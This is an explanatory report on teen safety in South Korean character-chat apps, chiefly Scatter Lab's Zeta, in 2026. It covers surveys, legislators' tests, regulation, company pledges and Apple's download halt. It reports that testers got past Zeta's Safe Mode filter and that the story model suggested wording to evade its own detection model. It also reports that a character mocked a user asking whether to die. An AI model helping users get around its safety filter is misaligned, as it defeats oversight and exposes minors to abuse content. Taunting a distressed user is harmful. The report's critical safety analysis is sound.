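By then legislators could cite a new survey by Green Umbrella, a South Korean children's charity, which questioned 3,300 people aged 14 and over about AI chatbots in the spring of 2026. According to 이, 94.4% had used one, and 75.3% of those users had acted on a chatbot's answer or seriously considered doing so. The second figure may be less alarming than it sounds, because advice on homework would count towards it as much as advice on self-harm.

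About a third of respondents had also confided in a chatbot when they were struggling or depressed. The technology news site ZDNet Korea reported in September 2026 that, among those who had asked about self-harm, suicide, or illegal, violent or sexual matters, an average of 52% received an answer. Lee Ju-hee told the 2026 audit that these teenagers had received "specific" answers.

The 52% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what counted as "an answer". Some teenagers may have been urged to call a helpline, which is the right response, but the finding is much worse if the chatbots gave specific instructions. The percentage also covers only teenagers who had asked such questions, not all respondents. Lee cited it while criticising Zeta, but Green Umbrella had asked about chatbots in general. Many of the answers may have come from general assistants such as ChatGPT, and a character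 in a story may respond to the same question quite differently.

Green Umbrella also asked young people which protections they wanted. The most common answer was limits on entering personal information (39.7%), followed by blocking dangerous questions and answers (28.9%). Automatic referral to counselling in a crisis drew 11.8%, and time limits only 6.2%. Teenagers may not be the best judges of how long they should spend on an app, and heavy users have an obvious reason to oppose a limit. Still, their answers support Park Hyung-bin, a professor of ethics education at Seoul National University of Education, who argued to ZDNet Korea for safety standards suited to each age and lessons in using AI rather than an outright ban.

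None of this research examined Zeta's own users, and the students in the 2023 study had used Luda. Neither the critics nor the company cited a study of Zeta's users in these exchanges, and it is unclear whether anyone has done one. Scatter Lab is in the best position to help with one, and could report how often its filters block a message, how many users in Safe Mode see a referral to counselling, and whether the users who chat longest try to cut down. The National Assembly Research Service recommended that the law require operators to assess the risks of their chatbots and publish the results.

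## Failed tests, official action and the company's response, autumn 2026

In autumn 2026 staff of Hwang Jung-a, a Democratic Party legislator, tested Zeta's safeguards. They stayed in Safe Mode and opened scenarios that included characters written as minors. The detection model blocked about 200 messages, according to Asia News Agency (아시아뉴스통신). But the staff kept looking for ways around it, and some messages that it should have blocked got through. These depicted sexual violence, sexual exploitation and blackmail. Hwang's office has kept the methods private so that nobody can copy them.

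In some cases, after a block, the model that writes the stories also suggested wording that might get past the detection model, then continued the scene. This may be a side effect of training on the replies users prefer, since users usually want a blocked story to continue. A stricter detection model would not be enough, because the story model also has to stop helping users evade it.

Kim Seon-min of the Rebuilding Korea Party presented another test on 12 October at the science and technology committee's parliamentary audit. Her staff used an account without adult verification, switched on the protection for young users and asked a character whether they should die. The character mocked them, asking whether this was the same old trick. As the chat continued, the AI wrote scenes of death and mourning.

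Kim Seon-min criticised three services at the hearing: Zeta; its rival Crack, run by the South Korean company Wrtn Technologies; and 바이어스. 안 and 서 did not report which service produced the exchange. They called the protective setting "Safe Mode", which is Zeta's term, but they may have used the term for all three services. The exchange is therefore evidence about character chat in general, not Zeta in particular.

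### What the tests can show

Both tests show that a protected account can receive content the protection is supposed to stop, but not how often this happens. The 200 blocks mean little without the number of harmful messages that got through. If ten got through, the filter stopped about 95% of harmful messages, and if 200 did, it stopped half.

Hwang's staff were also trying to break the filter, which most users never do. But some teenagers will be just as persistent. If one in a thousand of Zeta's 380,000 users aged 19 or under were, that would be 380 people.

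Kim Seon-min's staff seem to have got this result with a plain question that a distressed teenager might ask, without any tricks. That makes it more worrying. But it is a single exchange, and the published account leaves out how the character was written and what came before the question. The AI may have been playing a cruel character and stayed in role when it should have dropped the story.

To estimate how often Zeta fails, someone would have to read a large random sample of ordinary conversations. If reviewers read 3,000 random replies and found nothing wrong, they could still be 95% confident only that fewer than about one reply in 1,000 was harmful. At 2.3 billion exchanges a month, there could still be up to 2.3 million harmful replies. Deliberate attacks like Hwang's are better at finding such rare failures than sampling, which is more useful for counting common ones.

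Scatter Lab did not dispute Hwang's findings. It said it took seriously that harmful conversations had appeared in a setting people could use without adult verification. Hwang thanked the company for admitting the problem and acting quickly. She also asked the government to advise start-ups on AI safety so that safety would not hold them back later.

### An audit without Kim

The science and technology committee had summoned Kim Jong-yoon to the hearing on 12 October to answer questions about the risks of AI chatbots. He sent a statement saying he could not attend because of a business trip abroad. The education committee had summoned him for 23 October, and he missed that hearing too. A company representative told ZDNet Korea that the second date clashed with a trip arranged in advance. Kim was due to attend a forum in Japan.

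The explanation is plausible, since Japan is Zeta's second-largest market. But the 2025 audit had collapsed before anyone could question him, so he has gone through two audits without answering a legislator's question about Zeta. His company issued a written announcement on the morning he was due to testify, but this gave legislators no chance to ask follow-up questions. They could have asked him how many harmful messages the filters miss, or whether the company would stop treating hours of use as a measure of success.

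Instead, they questioned Kim Jong-cheol, who chairs the government's media and communications commission (방송미디어통신위원회), a separate body from the regulator that reviews online content. Lee Ju-hee told him that neither parents nor teachers can step in when a child is talking to an AI. She wanted the law to require age checks, a guardian's consent, time limits and a procedure for dangerous conversations. 안 and 서 reported that he agreed "in principle" and promised to work with other ministries to amend the law on information networks or the AI Basic Act, the country's general AI law.

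Kim Seon-min asked whether he had ever checked that the safeguards worked. He replied only that there had been blind spots. She asked the commission to consider requiring operators to register, inspecting their safeguards and penalising companies that fall short, including foreign ones. Inspectors could use the register to identify which operators to inspect, though registration itself would not block any messages.

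She also revealed that 76 of 119 complaints about character chat were still under review. Some had been waiting for 494 days, since early June 2025. She asked for a deadline for decisions. The backlog weakens any argument that users can simply report to the authorities whatever the filters miss.

A bill covering most of Lee's demands already existed. ZDNet Korea reported that the "Our Children's AI Safety Package" came before the full science and technology committee on 8 September. It provides for checks on minors' age and identity, consent from a legal guardian, rules on how and how long minors may use chatbots, and a response to high-risk situations such as self-harm. The bill was at an early stage and still needed approval from the committee and then the whole Assembly. When Lee called for rapid legislation five weeks later, the commission chair was still talking about future amendments.

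The commission also wants to use data from past reviews of content harmful to children to build a filter that companies can attach to their services. It is considering an age check that would tell a company only whether a user is an adult or a minor, not the user's name or birth date. This would remove one objection to age checks, that a company once punished for misusing private messages should not collect more personal data.

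### What Scatter Lab changed and what it promised

Scatter Lab responded in October by announcing emergency changes to Safe Mode and a list of plans for the fourth quarter. On 17 November it announced a reorganisation and added detail to the plans, as described in 이 (2026), in *[AI는 지금] '19금' 캐릭터챗 심의 초읽기…업계, 청소년 보호 고삐*.

| Measure | Announced | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger detection and blocking in Safe Mode | October | Rollout to all Safe Mode users due by 18 October |
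| A warning, then a suspended chat, then a reset chat after repeated blocks | October | Rollout due by 18 October |
| Story model that avoids unsuitable scenes and refuses to help users evade filters | October | Promised for the fourth quarter |
| Detection model that considers the context of a conversation | October | Promised for the fourth quarter |
| Monthly adversarial testing, in which testers try to break the safeguards | October | Promised for the fourth quarter |
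| Limits for minors of three hours a day and 100,000 won a month | October | Promised in South Korea by the end of the year |
| Age ratings for content | October | Promised for the fourth quarter |
| Trust and Safety team | 17 November | Launched |
| Half of the main AI developers assigned to moderation models | 17 November | Planned |
| Review of plots at three stages | 17 November | Planned |
| Regular reminders that the character is an AI, and notices about self-harm | 17 November | Planned |

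The escalating penalties respond most directly to Hwang's test, because her staff succeeded by trying repeatedly. A user who keeps triggering the filter will now lose the conversation. But the penalties start only when the detection model flags something, so they do nothing about harmful messages it misses. The planned changes to the story model matter more because they would address its tendency to suggest ways around the filter. A detection model that uses context should also be better at catching scenes that gradually become abusive.

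Penalties would be a poor response to the other test. If the filter treats talk of suicide as a harmful attempt, a distressed teenager who keeps raising it could receive a warning and then lose the chat. The company should exempt such messages from the penalties and refer the user to counselling, as Zeta already does after repeated mentions. The notices promised in November may appear sooner, because the company described them as a response to sensitive content and did not mention repetition. But a notice would not remove a character's taunt. To do that, the company would have to change what the story model writes or block its reply.

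The three-stage review covers a plot when its creator writes it, when it is released and when the app displays it to users. Scatter Lab's AI models will check the text and images and give each plot an age rating. This should catch characters with an obviously unsuitable description, such as the stalker that a reviewer found in 2025. The last stage is important for plots that creators published before the review existed. The company also plans a separate model, with standards that depend on the user's age, for scenes that turn harmful only during a live chat.

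The company also promised to check samples regularly and use the results, along with users' reports, to improve its rules and models. Together, these checks and the monthly attacks could provide both kinds of evidence missing from the legislators' tests, but the reported plans do not include publishing the results.

### The limits for minors

Accounts differ on the purpose of the time and spending limits. 이데일리's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026) presented them on 11 October as part of the response to sexual conversations involving underage characters. The company said in its announcement the next day that they were meant to prevent overuse. The company's explanation makes more sense, because a harmful scene can take only a few minutes and a time limit would do little to prevent it.

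The app will suggest a break as a young user nears three hours and then stop the session. This limit is generous. It is slightly above the 2 hours and 46 minutes a day that Mobile Index estimated for June 2025, so it would mainly affect the heaviest users. A teenager could still spend 21 hours a week with a character. The spending limit of about $68 a month would cover four of the $14.99 passes listed in Apple's store.

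Wrtn had announced the same two limits for Crack in September, but planned to apply them from early 2027, slightly later than Scatter Lab. Minors on Crack will need a guardian's verified consent to get more time or spend more, though some guardians may approve every request. Scatter Lab calls its limits "basic", which leaves open whether it will allow exceptions.

The comparison with Crack is important because so many of its users are teenagers: 257,635 in August 2026, or 47.8% of its monthly total, according to Mobile Index. Wrtn has also promised age ratings, reviews of characters, limits on search and recommendations, and extra filters. In July it set up a user committee on AI safety, and its chief executive attended the first meeting, 이 reported. Both companies are making similar promises and choosing their own standards.

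All the limits depend on knowing who is a minor, and minors may be able to avoid them by giving a false birth date. It would be safer to apply the limits to everyone who has not passed the adult check. This would inconvenience adults in Safe Mode, but they could remove the limits by verifying their age.

### Kim takes charge of safety

In the October announcement, released on the day he missed the hearing, Kim promised to "actively participate" in discussions between government and industry about protecting users. He also said he would build an AI entertainment service that people could trust, 이 reported.

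The new Trust and Safety team will oversee policy, technology and daily operations. It reports directly to Kim, although Scatter Lab has a second chief executive, Park Se-woong, as Edaily noted. One advantage is that Kim can delay a popular feature and now also answers for its safety. But he is also responsible for growth, and the final decision remains his. An outside reviewer would have less reason to favour longer use of the app.

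Assigning half of the main AI developers to moderation may be the largest commitment in either announcement, since they could otherwise be making the stories more entertaining. The company did not say how many developers that is or how long the assignment would last. Zeta has had detection models since 2024, and Hwang's staff got past them, so the new ones will have to be much better.

### The content regulator's review

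The Korea Media Communications Standards Commission, which reviews online content, met 15 operators of AI chat services in Seoul on 21 October. It had found that some services carried sexualised images and descriptions, and that some AIs responded to suggestive messages with detailed descriptions of sexual acts, according to 박 (2026), in *AI 채팅서 성적 대화·선정적 캐릭터 확산...11월 심의*. The published findings did not identify the services.

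The regulator asked operators to check both what users type and what the AI writes, and to improve how users report problems. It wanted them to separate adult content clearly and label it as harmful to youth. It also asked for effective age checks, such as mobile phone verification, instead of relying on a birth date the user types in. It warned that even verified age limits need regular testing because people find ways around them.

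Unlike Scatter Lab's November plans, these requests include a phone check for every user. The company's promises include age ratings and age-appropriate conversation standards, but without reliable ages, the app could apply the standards for one age group to a user from another. The operators agreed that young people needed protection, but said start-ups had limited staff and resources. This is a fair concern for a small company, and the government's planned filter might help. Scatter Lab would find it harder to make this argument because Zeta is profitable.

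By 17 November the regulator had notified several operators, including Scatter Lab and Wrtn, that it was considering whether to class material on their services as "media harmful to youth". It had not made a final decision. It was collecting the companies' responses and planned to review the cases together.

Under the Youth Protection Act, a company offering material in this category must label it, verify the age and identity of anyone seeking access, and refuse minors. If the regulator included only Zeta's adult plots, the decision would mostly make the existing division between Safe Mode and Unlimited Mode a legal duty. If it included the whole service, Zeta would have to exclude most of its users aged 19 or under and verify everyone else, which would leave Safe Mode with little purpose.

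A narrower decision would fit the law better, since officials can examine a character's picture and description before anyone chats. But it would leave the problem Hwang's test found largely unsolved, because the sexual violence appeared during conversations in Safe Mode. The regulator said it would investigate whether each service's restrictions worked in practice. That evidence should count for more than what a service calls its settings.

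### Apple stops new downloads

Zeta disappeared from searches in Apple's App Store, and new downloads stopped on 7 November. Existing users could keep using the app and reinstall it from their purchase history. Scatter Lab directed new iPhone users to the web version. Two days later it added that purchases and subscription renewals still worked, ZDNet Korea reported.

On 17 November the company said Apple had not given it a specific reason for the halt, but that it believed the halt was connected to standards for protecting users in overseas markets. RolePlaya, another role-play service, listed PolyBuzz, Tipsy Chat and Chai among similar apps that had disappeared in October, though it was unclear whether Apple had removed them. Crack remained available, so Apple had not banned all Korean character chat apps.

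Apple had recently tightened two sets of rules. On 16 October it clarified that developers must prevent and remove AI-generated sexual images of people who have not consented, and warned that it could remove apps that failed to. In early November it announced a minimum rating of 18+ for apps in which a virtual companion exchanges romantic or sexual content with the user. A new rating question took effect on 16 November, and developers have until 12 January 2027 to answer it. Zeta's downloads stopped nine days before that rule took effect, so the rule alone does not explain the halt, though both may reflect the same concern.

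The 18+ rule could still have a larger effect than the halt. Apple's store rated Zeta 12+ in 2025, and romance is central to some of the app's most popular characters. Those characters offer the romantic exchanges with users that Apple asks about, though Kim can argue that they are figures in a story and not companions. If Apple applies the rule to Zeta, Scatter Lab will have to accept an adult rating or remove the romance from its iPhone app.

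Wrtn has chosen the adult rating. 이 reported that Wrtn would raise Crack's minimum age on Apple devices from 15 to 18, and that its Japanese service already had an adult rating. But an App Store rating does not restrict access to a website, so as long as teenagers can open Zeta in a browser, Scatter Lab will still have to check their ages and moderate their conversations itself.
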